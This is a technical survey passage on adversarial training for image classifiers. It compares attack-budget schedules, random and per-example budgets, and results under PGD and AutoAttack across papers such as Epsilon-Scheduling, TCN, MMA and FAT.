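The researchers first fine-tuned two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, at constant budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with fine-tuning without attacks. At 4/255, the smallest drop was 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy ended below 5%, which also kept robust accuracy below 5%.

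The damage depended more on the task than on the network. It was smallest on Caltech-256, whose categories look very different from one another, and largest on Aircraft, whose classes are close variants of the same object.

### A budget that waits, rises and holds

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, uses no attacks at first, then raises the budget in a straight line and holds it at the target:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1<t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

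Here t is the epoch, T₁ is 12 and T₂ is 37, out of 50 epochs. With a target of 8/255, the budget is 0 at epoch 12, 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and 8/255 from epoch 37 on. Ngnawé and colleagues chose T₁ and T₂ based on fine-tuning Swin on Aircraft, the worst failure they had seen, and used the same values for every other network and dataset.

They compared this schedule with a constant budget on six networks. Four were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs: ViT, Swin, and two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, which trains networks to match images with their captions. The attack was AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, with seven steps in training and ten in testing. The table gives the average percent accuracy of the six networks, with the test budget equal to the target.

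| Dataset | Target (× 1/255) | Clean, constant | Clean, scheduled | Robust, constant | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 4 | 65.42 | 81.02 | 43.00 | 48.93 |
| CUB | 4 | 47.24 | 77.39 | 23.56 | 34.60 |
| Dogs | 4 | 46.00 | 70.82 | 18.82 | 21.50 |
| Cars | 4 | 25.73 | 82.43 | 14.22 | 45.33 |
| Aircraft | 4 | 6.37 | 69.23 | 3.47 | 29.82 |
| Caltech-256 | 8 | 50.37 | 75.48 | 25.67 | 33.55 |
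| CUB | 8 | 19.45 | 70.16 | 5.26 | 17.44 |
| Dogs | 8 | 19.95 | 59.02 | 5.66 | 8.59 |
| Cars | 8 | 4.65 | 77.25 | 2.50 | 28.45 |
| Aircraft | 8 | 2.58 | 64.83 | 1.77 | 20.52 |

The schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, at both targets. At 8/255, the paper's text reports higher robust accuracy for the schedule in 28 of the 30, but the detailed results show 27. The difference is ResNet-50 on Dogs, where the constant budget gave 6.95% and the schedule 6.92%. At 4/255, the constant budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine combinations, by 0.1 to 5.3 points.

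None of those nine cases involved Aircraft, Cars or a CLIP network, the settings where constant budgets failed worst. In 11 of the 30 settings at 4/255, the constant budget gave a clean accuracy of at least 60%, and in seven of those 11 it also gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule. So the schedule's large average gains come mostly from settings where constant-budget training fails. When constant-budget training works, the schedule mainly improves clean accuracy and sometimes slightly lowers robustness.

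### Expected robustness and what it rewards

Ngnawé and colleagues also score each model by its expected robustness, which is its mean accuracy over all test budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_{\text{target}}]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

In practice they attack the model at every budget that is a whole multiple of 1/255 and join the results with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, clean accuracy and accuracy at 4/255 each make up one eighth of the score, and the accuracies at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 each make up a quarter. The next table gives some individual results in percent.

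| Network and dataset | Target (× 1/255) | Budget | Clean | Robust | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ConvNeXt, Cars | 4 | Constant | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.23 |
| | | Scheduled | 90.90 | 74.10 | 84.33 |
| Swin, Caltech-256 | 4 | Constant | 79.97 | 57.16 | 69.19 |
| | | Scheduled | 85.43 | 56.39 | 72.04 |
| ConvNeXt, Dogs | 4 | Constant | 68.90 | 31.61 | 50.61 |
| | | Scheduled | 78.39 | 26.31 | 53.19 |
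| Swin, Dogs | 8 | Constant | 46.05 | 11.08 | 26.69 |
| | | Scheduled | 60.49 | 8.73 | 31.14 |

For CLIP-ConvNeXt on Cars, the schedule turned a useless model into the most robust one in the comparison. For Swin on Caltech-256, the models trained with and without the schedule are nearly tied at the target budget, but the scheduled one has higher expected robustness because it is more accurate on clean images. On Dogs, the scheduled ConvNeXt is 5.3 points worse at the target budget but still has higher expected robustness.

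The schedule does better on this measure in all 60 comparisons. The measure suits a setting where some inputs are unaltered and others carry perturbations of varying size. It doesn't suit a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to pick a budget at random when the full one works at least as well. Against such an attacker, only accuracy at the target budget matters, and the schedule usually but not always does better on it.

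### Whether a late start explains the failure

In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy (accuracy on images held back to monitor training) starts to climb in the first epoch. With a constant budget of 4/255, it didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets lengthened the delay, and some models never passed 5%. Ngnawé and colleagues report a correlation of more than 90% between the length of this delay and the size of the accuracy loss. They suggest that a network that starts improving late has too few epochs left to learn the task.

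The correlation between delay and final accuracy would be high even if delay had no effect on accuracy. Both quantities come from the same accuracy curve, and a run that never passes 5% has the longest possible delay and a final accuracy below 5% by definition. A large budget or a difficult task could also both delay learning and lower final accuracy, without the delay causing the lower accuracy. Training with the constant budget for more epochs would be a better test. If delay is the whole problem, the runs that started learning late should eventually catch up. The paper leaves open whether delay is the only cause.

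During the delay, when Swin trained on Cars at a constant 4/255, its loss on clean images stayed almost equal to its loss on attacked ones for about 20 epochs. A network that responds to the content of an image would normally do better on the clean copy, so this one was probably close to ignoring its input, much like the small networks of Mądry and colleagues that predicted a single class. Under the schedule, the loss on attacked images fell to about the same level by epoch 37, but the loss on clean images was much lower, so the two runs seem to have reached different solutions.

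Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues also report in *LORE* that existing methods for adversarially fine-tuning image encoders are often unstable, especially early on, and that this instability lowers clean accuracy.

### Sudden jumps, random budgets and slower rises

Changing the schedule is a better way to find the cause. Ngnawé and colleagues did this most thoroughly for Swin on Cars. The first two columns of this table give the epoch at which the budget starts rising from zero and the epoch at which it reaches its target.

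| Starts | Reaches target | Clean, target 4/255 | Robust, target 4/255 | Clean, target 8/255 | Robust, target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant) | 60.2 | 31.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 21.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 5 (jump) | 64.2 | 29.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 26.0 |
| 12 | 12 (jump) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
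| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 | 78.1 | 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7 | 43.2 | 78.0 | 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 | 81.1 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 25 (jump) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The jumps count against the simplest version of the delay theory, that the network only needs time to learn the task before facing full-strength attacks. Swin could already classify the cars after 12 epochs without attacks, but when full-strength attacks began, validation accuracy dropped to where it had started and never recovered. The final model was far worse than one attacked at 4/255 from the beginning. The sudden attacks seem to wipe out what the network has just learned. The falling learning rate may also make it harder for the network to learn the task again. Gupta and colleagues saw a milder version of this on CIFAR-10, where a direct switch to PGD worked before the learning rate dropped but not after.

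A gradual rise prevents the collapse even without clean epochs at the start. Raising the budget from epoch 0 to epoch 30 gave 44.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly more than the standard schedule, though clean accuracy was 6.3 points lower. The clean epochs therefore mostly help clean accuracy.

Time at the full budget matters too. A run that started at epoch 12 and reached its target at epoch 50 had the highest clean accuracy at both targets, but its robust accuracy was 7 points lower than the standard schedule's. Robust accuracy was highest when the budget reached its target by epoch 25 or 30. These are test results for one network on one dataset, so they are a poor guide to the exact epochs for other tasks. They show, however, that the standard schedule was not specially tuned to this network and dataset.

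The researchers also tried drawing a new budget for each epoch uniformly at random between zero and the target. These random budgets average half the target, and the standard schedule averages 51% of it over the 50 epochs, so the two methods apply nearly the same amount of attack in a different order. The order made a large difference on the harder tasks. At a target of 4/255, Swin on Aircraft reached 7.9% robust accuracy with random budgets and 32.0% with the schedule. For CLIP-ConvNeXt on Cars, the figures were 3.9% and 74.1%. On Caltech-256, Swin's results with constant, random and scheduled budgets were within two points of each other. Large budgets early in training appear to cause the low robust accuracy on the harder tasks, even when clean or nearly clean epochs come between them.

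These results don't support keeping the budget small throughout fine-tuning. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) includes CLIP models fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) at a constant budget of 1/255 or 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the models trained at 4/255 were more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class set) with all three training methods tested. For example, one of the methods, TeCoA, scored 7.72% on CIFAR-10 after training at 1/255 and 11.83% after training at 4/255.

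### Robust starting models and easier tasks

Earlier work on robust fine-tuning mostly assumed an already robust network, and Ziquan Liu and colleagues (2023) called robust pretraining indispensable. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also ran their schedule on four adversarially pretrained networks. These networks did much better with a constant budget, and the schedule usually raised their clean accuracy but lowered their robust accuracy. On Cars at 4/255, it raised the robust Swin's clean accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6% and lowered its robust accuracy from 60.1% to 54.2%. There were exceptions, such as the same network at 8/255, where robust accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.1%.

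One would expect this if the schedule helps mainly by protecting fragile features during the first epochs. A network whose features are already robust to attacks needs less of this protection, and the clean epochs may even weaken its robustness.

Robust pretraining still has an advantage in some cases. On Cars, the ordinary Swin with the schedule had higher clean accuracy than the robust Swin with a constant budget, but its robust accuracy was only 43.2%, about 17 points lower. The best model on Cars at 4/255, however, was CLIP-ConvNeXt, which had no robust pretraining. It reached 74.1%, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt with a constant budget. CLIP-ConvNeXt had learned from about two billion captioned images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining, but it shows that a good result is possible without it.

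Some tasks hardly need a schedule. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, Swin reached 85.07% robust accuracy at a constant 4/255 and 85.48% with the schedule. The gain at 8/255 was 2.9 points. Both networks tested on ImageNette had been pretrained on ImageNet, so there was little new to learn. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet ViT on CIFAR-10 at a constant 8/255 for 40 epochs. The ViT reached 85.04% accuracy on clean images and 43.60% under twenty-step PGD. By contrast, in the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, a ViT given the same constant budget on Cars ended with 3.6% clean accuracy.

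CIFAR-10 has ten easily distinguished classes with 5,000 training images each. An epoch on a dataset of this size contains many more weight updates than an epoch on one of the small datasets above. Part of the delay on the small datasets may be due to too few updates, which is another reason to want longer constant-budget runs.

### A stronger test attack, and doubts about the baseline

Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test, so Ngnawé and colleagues used AutoAttack to repeat four of their comparisons, all on Swin. The figures are robust accuracy in percent.

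| Dataset | Budget (× 1/255) | Constant, PGD | Constant, AutoAttack | Scheduled, PGD | Scheduled, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Cars | 4 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 42.0 |
| Aircraft | 8 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Cars | 8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 23.5 | 22.9 |

On Aircraft and Cars, the two datasets where the schedule leads by most, AutoAttack lowered every score by 2 points or less, and the scheduled models lost no more than the others. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the large gains. The close results on Caltech-256, CUB and Dogs were not tested with AutoAttack, and a change of a point or two could reverse several of them.

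Robust overfitting is also unlikely here, though it may explain why warm-up sometimes seemed to help in training from scratch. The researchers tested every model at the end of training and saw almost no late drop in robust accuracy.

A bigger worry is that the baseline may be poorly tuned. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for the constant budget and reused them for the schedule, which should favour the constant budget. However, they compared settings by clean accuracy, in a search that was limited to 30 minutes and dropped weak candidates early. A full training run took between 15 minutes and an hour. If a constant-budget run shows no progress for 25 epochs, such a search can't easily distinguish good settings from bad ones.

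The constant-budget results are erratic enough to make this plausible. On CUB, ConvNeXt had higher clean accuracy than Swin at a constant 4/255 (76.34% against 72.25%), but at 8/255 ConvNeXt fell to 5.02% and Swin to 45.89%. The paper also gives two different clean accuracies, 13.2% and 6.5%, for Swin on Cars at a constant 8/255. Its significance tests compare the 30 pairs of models and strongly favour the schedule, but they don't measure how much the results for a single setting vary from run to run. Better tuning might make some of the failed baselines work. Even then, the schedule would be easier to use, because it works with borrowed settings on 30 combinations, while a constant budget would need a careful search for each one.

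### Raising attack quality in few-shot tuning

*DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) keeps the budget fixed but optimises the attack better as fine-tuning proceeds. It applies the falling FOSC target from the previous section to CLIP, which it fine-tunes with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so it suits tasks with very little data. The main experiment used four training images per class. The FOSC target starts at 0.1, and the loss also penalises differences between the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images.

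The table gives accuracy in percent for the CLIP transformer that divides images into 16 × 16 pixel patches, one of two CLIP transformers tested. UCF101, the action dataset, consists of still images here.

| Dataset | Clean, tuned without attacks | Clean, fixed PGD | Clean, DAC-LoRA | Robust, tuned without attacks | Robust, fixed PGD | Robust, DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.16 | 82.60 | 94.20 | 29.19 | 61.01 | 72.86 |
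| DTD (textures) | 63.73 | 37.59 | 55.20 | 6.68 | 19.50 | 31.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 80.99 | 4.80 | 81.98 | 10.08 | 3.24 | 44.45 |
| UCF101 | 80.44 | 1.14 | 71.85 | 4.00 | 1.14 | 37.75 |

With fixed PGD, the model did little better than guessing on Pets and UCF101. DAC-LoRA avoided this collapse and was more robust on all four datasets. On the surface, this looks like the improvement from raising ε, except that DAC-LoRA raises attack quality instead.

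The budgets behind these numbers are unclear, however. Umrajkar says the DAC-LoRA models were trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255, but a second table in the paper repeats the same robust accuracies and gives both budgets as 2/255. With both at 8/255, that table lists only 27.45% for Pets and 26.38% for UCF101. A test budget of 2/255 seems more likely, because the CLIP model tuned without attacks kept 29.19% on Caltech101, while untuned CLIP kept at most 0.04% at 4/255 on the three datasets mentioned above from *Diversifying Counterattacks*.

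The DAC-LoRA paper doesn't state the training budget for fixed PGD, or whether that baseline used the same extra penalty in its loss. If fixed PGD trained at 8/255 while DAC-LoRA trained at 2/255, the smaller budget alone could have prevented the collapse. Running fixed PGD at 2/255 with the same loss would show whether the rising attack quality contributes anything. Umrajkar tested only with twenty-step PGD and presents the work as a proof of concept.

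## Budgets drawn at random or set for each example

A budget schedule gives every image in a batch the same budget. Training can instead draw the budget at random, or set it for each image according to how easily the model misclassifies that image. These methods often improve clean accuracy. The papers that propose them usually report little or no loss of robustness, and sometimes a gain. Under AutoAttack, however, most of the gains in robust accuracy shrink to less than a point, and a few turn into large losses. Larger gains remain when some classes have far fewer training images than others and the rare classes get larger budgets.

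### Averaging the loss over many budgets

With random budgets, the training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right],$$

where 𝒫 is the distribution of budgets. In practice, the algorithm draws one ε for each image or batch, runs the attack at that budget and updates the weights. If 𝒫 always returns the same budget, this is ordinary adversarial training.

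Training on random budgets differs from training at their average. Suppose a model's worst-case loss is 0.4 on clean images, 1.0 at a budget of 4 and 2.2 at a budget of 8. If half the draws are 0 and half are 8, the average loss is 1.3, compared with 1.0 at the mean budget of 4. The average is higher whenever the loss curves upward as the budget ε grows, as it does for a linear classifier with the logistic loss. The training inputs also differ, because half the random draws allow perturbations of size 8, which a constant budget of 4 rules out.

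The random objective suits a defender who expects attacks of many sizes. When 𝒫 is uniform from zero to the target, the objective is the training counterpart of expected robustness, the measure Ngnawé and colleagues used to score their models. If only accuracy at 8/255 matters, training on smaller budgets can help only indirectly.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recommended random budgets in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an early study of adversarial training on ImageNet. They found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they drew ε separately for each attacked image. Their best results came from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 8, restricted to between 0 and 16. About 72% of these draws fall below 8, and their mean is about 5.8.

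They trained with single-step attacks, which can leave a network resistant only to perturbations of particular sizes. This may explain why fixed budgets did so badly. Sridhar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at a fixed budget with PGD, a multi-step attack, and those models also resisted smaller attacks. So the original argument for random budgets is weaker when the training attack takes many steps.

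Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) drew the budget from a Beta distribution. If u is the budget as a fraction of its maximum, the probability density is proportional to $u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}$, and the mean is a/(a + b). Setting a = b = 1 makes every budget equally likely, while a = 2 and b = 6 favour small budgets, with a mean of a quarter of the maximum. The choice of a and b thus determines how much of the training uses large attacks. The distribution doesn't change as the model improves, unlike the loss-proportional one that Kinfu and Vidal used on video.

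Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared budgets drawn uniformly at random with fixed ones on CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy for ResNet-18 under twenty-step PGD, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Training budget | Clean | ε_test = 1 | ε_test = 2 | ε_test = 4 | ε_test = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
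| Fixed at 8 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Uniform | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |

The mean of the uniform draw was at most 4, yet it beat the fixed budget of 4 by 2.6 points at a test budget of 8, and lost 0.9 points on clean images. So the occasional large attacks do add something that a constant average-sized attack doesn't. But at a test budget of 8, the uniform draw was still 3.9 points behind training at 8. Random budgets landed between the two fixed ones on clean accuracy and at the largest test budget, so they look mostly like another way to choose a compromise. (In fine-tuning on difficult tasks, uniform draws did much worse than this.)

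### A network that receives the budget as an input

One set of weights has to serve every budget in the distribution. Hou and Liu's main proposal, the threat-conditional network or TCN, loosens this constraint by giving the network ε along with the image. The network first converts ε into a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies, which makes it easier to learn a complicated dependence on a single number. A small extra network turns this list into a scale Γ and a shift B for each channel, where a channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes. The main network then adjusts its features ℱ(x) accordingly:

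$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot\mathcal F(x)+B(\varepsilon)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each channel by its own scale. This increases ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6%. In all 16 layers that Hou and Liu examined, the average multiplier falls as ε rises, but by less than 4 percentage points between clean images and 8/255.

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, three in seven training draws were clean, and budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 each made up one in seven, so the mean budget was only about 2.1/255. The next table compares TCN with ordinary adversarial training, which needs a separate model for each column, trained at that column's test budget. For TCN, the testers set the input to the true test budget.

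| Network and test attack | Model | ε_test = 1 | ε_test = 2 | ε_test = 4 | ε_test = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | Matched | 86.80 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 |
| | TCN | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Matched | 83.65 | 75.03 | 56.07 | 31.29 |
| | TCN | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | Matched | 88.55 | 81.91 | 68.66 | 45.09 |
| | TCN | 88.49 | 82.32 | 68.87 | 46.63 |
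| WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | Matched | 85.66 | 77.53 | 63.09 | 37.51 |
| | TCN | 86.36 | 76.03 | 52.76 | 24.47 |

Under AutoAttack, TCN beats the best fixed-budget model only at 1/255. At 8/255 it trails the matched model by 6.0 points on ResNet-18 and 13.0 on the larger network. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that TCN matches or beats the best fixed-budget model at every test budget and under every attack they tried. The PGD results come close to supporting the claim, so PGD evidently misses many perturbations that fool TCN.

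The matched models are also weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained at a constant 8/255, kept 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 31.29% here. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs with a small weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and both choices can reduce robustness. A stronger baseline would widen TCN's deficit unless the same changes improved TCN by as much.

TCN also needs the attack budget as an input, but a defender won't know that budget in practice, and Hou and Liu leave inferring it to future work. Setting the input to 0 gives 93.85% accuracy on clean images but only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. Setting it to 8 raises accuracy under that attack to 45.16% but lowers clean accuracy to 87.44%. The true budget isn't always the best input. At a test budget of 4, TCN was 66.36% accurate with an input of 4 and 69.80% accurate with an input of 8. Similarly, ordinary models often do better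 when trained with a budget above the test budget.

Results on other data are uneven even without AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the wide TCN scored 21.82% under PGD at 8/255, while the model trained at 8/255 scored 39.61%. Hou and Liu also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying news articles under an attack that replaces words. At the loosest limit on replacements, TCN scored 19.8% and the model trained at that limit scored 23.3%.

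### Raising or lowering each image's budget

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argued that a uniform budget is too large for some images. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, forcing the model to give the same answer everywhere within 8/255 may bend that boundary in a way that hurts other images. Their method, instance-adaptive adversarial training, stores a budget for every training image and updates it as follows:

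1. Attack the image at a budget slightly above the stored one. If the model still classifies it correctly, the larger budget becomes the candidate.
2. If the model fails, attack at the stored budget. If the model now succeeds, the stored budget is the candidate.
3. If the model fails again, the candidate is a budget slightly below the stored one.
4. Move the stored budget a fraction of the way towards the candidate.

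Suppose the stored budget is 6, the search step is 2 and the fraction is 0.1. An image that withstands an attack at 8 gets a new budget of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. One that fails at 8 but withstands an attack at 6 stays at 6, and one that fails at both drops to 5.8. Because the update is gradual, a chance result from a single attack doesn't change the budget much.

The rule gives smaller budgets to the images that are easiest to attack. This makes sense if an image is ambiguous or has the wrong label, but if the model hasn't learned the image yet, a smaller budget may leave the model vulnerable to attacks on it. Balaji and colleagues reported that the method raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness.

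### Setting the budget from the decision boundary

Ding and colleagues based their per-example method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), on their theorem about margins. For each correctly classified image, MMA uses PGD to find a perturbation that causes a mistake. It then runs a binary search along the line from the clean image to the attacked one to find the point where the prediction changes. The model trains on this point, and the point's distance from the clean image is that image's budget.

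Lowering the loss at the boundary pushes the boundary away from the image, so the next attack on that image needs a larger perturbation to reach it. The budget therefore grows with the margin, up to a maximum that the designer sets. Images whose margin exceeds the maximum no longer contribute to the margin part of the loss. The model trains on clean copies of misclassified images, because they have no positive margin to enlarge.

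The margin estimate is accurate only if the search finds the nearest boundary. PGD supplies one direction, and the search finds where that direction crosses into another class, but a different direction may cross sooner. The estimated margin is then too large, and the model never trains on the nearer weakness. AutoAttack searches in several ways, so it is more likely to find such a weakness at test time.

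### Friendly adversarial training and the class-mixing argument

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, or FAT, in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss. FAT looks for one that the model misclassifies by at least some margin ρ, and among these it prefers the lowest loss:

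$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x',y)-\min_{k}L(x',k)\ge\rho$$

Here L(x′, k) is the loss if k were the correct class. The condition requires some wrong class to have a loss at least ρ lower than that of the true class. If no permitted perturbation causes a misclassification, FAT uses the strongest one it can find.

FAT runs PGD and stops it τ steps after the first misclassification, where τ starts at zero and rises during training. Suppose the step size is 2, the budget is 8 and τ = 1. If an attack that starts from the clean image fools the model after two steps, it takes one more step and stops, so no pixel has moved by more than 6. If no step fools the model, the attack runs in full. FAT keeps the stated budget but weakens the optimisation, and an attack that stops early often ends well inside the budget.

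The argument for stopping early is that strong attacks on a poorly trained network push images deep into the regions of other classes, where they mix with images of those classes. The network then can't separate the classes, so training fails or clean accuracy suffers.

The claim about pushing images too far is plausible, because a network that has barely started training has small margins, and Ding and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to worry about budgets larger than those margins.

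Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues showed that strongly attacked images from two classes mix in the network's internal features. This overlap means that the current network confuses the images, which a successful attack causes almost by definition. In pixel space, CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 still look like the originals, so they still contain the information needed to tell the classes apart, and further training could correct the confusion.

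The conclusion that the network can't fit the attacked images is least convincing for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Constant-budget training works from the first epoch in that setting, and Pang and colleagues found that a warm-up didn't improve robustness. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising after accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall, so the network fits the training images well but fails to generalise from them. The conclusion is more convincing where a constant budget made training collapse, as at 24/255 or when fine-tuning a non-robust model on difficult tasks.

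### AutoAttack re-tests of per-example methods

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, retrained several of these methods using public code and tested them at 8/255. They applied FAT to TRADES, the combination FAT's inventors had found most effective. They also included Customized AT, which gives each image its own budget and softens its label by assigning some probability to wrong classes. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-5.

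| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customized AT | 93.31 | 66.11 | 16.76 | 49.35 |
| MMA | 87.40 | 54.50 | 42.36 | 12.14 |
| TRADES | 82.59 | 55.50 | 50.63 | 4.87 |
| TRADES with FAT | 84.23 | 55.21 | 50.70 | 4.51 |
| TRADES with interpolation | 84.65 | 56.86 | 50.99 | 5.87 |

Customized AT has the highest accuracy under PGD and by far the lowest under AutoAttack. The drop of almost 50 points means that PGD missed perturbations that fool the model. The table doesn't show whether the personal budgets or the softened labels caused this, and a fault in the public code could have contributed.

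MMA's accuracy falls 12 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while that of TRADES falls 5. MMA's AutoAttack score of 42.36% is close to the 41.44% that Croce and Hein measured on Ding and colleagues' own model, so the low result probably isn't due to poor retraining. Ye and colleagues suspect that training examples just past the boundary are too weak to teach resistance to stronger attacks. An overestimated margin could have the same effect. Compared with TRADES, MMA is 4.8 points more accurate on clean examples but 8.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

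The retest of FAT supports its inventors' claim that weaker attacks can improve clean accuracy without sacrificing robustness. Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by a negligible 0.07. But when Pang and colleagues applied early stopping to standard adversarial training, clean accuracy rose while AutoAttack accuracy fell. So FAT doesn't reliably improve robustness, and how much it reduces robustness, if at all, depends on the rest of the training method. TRADES also trains directly on clean images, which may explain some of the difference.

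The researchers who ran these retests were promoting a competing method, and they don't report the spread between runs for this table. That matters little for MMA and Customized AT, where the gaps are large, but it matters more for the three TRADES results, which are within 0.4 points of one another under AutoAttack.

### Shrinking an attack to a chosen margin

The last row of the table is Ye and colleagues' own method. It generates one full-strength PGD attack, then shrinks it towards the clean image until the model is wrong by only a small, fixed margin. The margin is the difference between the model's highest class score and its score for the correct class, after both pass through a softened probability function. Three rounds of halving the search range are enough to choose the size. Suppose the full attack reaches 8/255 and the margin exceeds the limit once the attack is more than 60%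 of its full size. The search tries 50%, where the margin is below the limit, then 75% and 62.5%, where it is above. It settles on 62.5%, a budget of 5/255.

Shrinking an existing attack takes less compute than running a new one at every candidate budget, but it works only if the shrunken attack is about as strong as a fresh attack of the same size. Ye and colleagues compared the losses from the two kinds of attack on three datasets and found that their ratio was usually close to 1.

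They designed the method for data with few labels. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and used another model to assign provisional labels to the remaining images. They also varied the maximum budget over time, so the rule's effect needs to be separated from the schedule's. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Maximum budget during training (× 1/255) | Without shrinking | With shrinking |
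|---|---|---|
| Constant at 8 | 50.68 | 50.90 |
| Rising to 8 | 50.66 | 50.52 |
| Rising to 10, then dropping to 8 | 50.85 | 51.21 |

Shrinking attacks for each image changed accuracy by +0.22, −0.14 and +0.36 points. The standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.22, so at most one of these differences is large relative to the variation between runs. In a second set of experiments with a different loss, shrinking added 0.01 points at a constant budget. Ye and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent, but that description fits the PGD and clean accuracy results better than the AutoAttack results. These small effects come from adding shrunken attacks to full-strength ones, which kept 60% of the weight in the robustness part of the loss on CIFAR-10.

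The schedule seems to matter at least as much. With shrinking used in both cases, a maximum that rose to 12/255 by epoch 70 and then returned to 8/255 reached 51.41%, compared with 50.90% for a constant maximum. This is another small gain from training with attacks larger than the test budget.

In training that used only shrunken attacks, a larger margin raised AutoAttack accuracy but lowered PGD and clean accuracy. Tuning a per-example rule by its PGD accuracy can therefore lead to the wrong setting.

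### Setting budgets by confidence rank

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the effect of using different attack budgets for easy and hard images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting. They split each batch of 128 images into four groups by the model's confidence in the correct class, then raised one group's budget from 8/255 to 16/255. This caused little trouble when the group was the one with the highest confidence, but made catastrophic overfitting more likely when it was the one with the lowest.

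They then used 32 groups of four images. Lowering the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the least confident group raised accuracy by 1.06 points on clean images, 0.47 under ten-step PGD and 0.41 under the C&W attack. Because only a few images' budgets changed, this is a cleaner test of per-example budgets than most. It supports the idea behind FAT that strong attacks on images the model already gets wrong can do harm. But the gains are small, and single-step training is unusually fragile.

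Their full method, Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance or DDG, sets each image's budget from its confidence rank r within the batch. In units of 1/255, with their settings, the rule is

$$\varepsilon_r=8+2\left[\tanh(r-8)-\tanh(120-r)\right].$$

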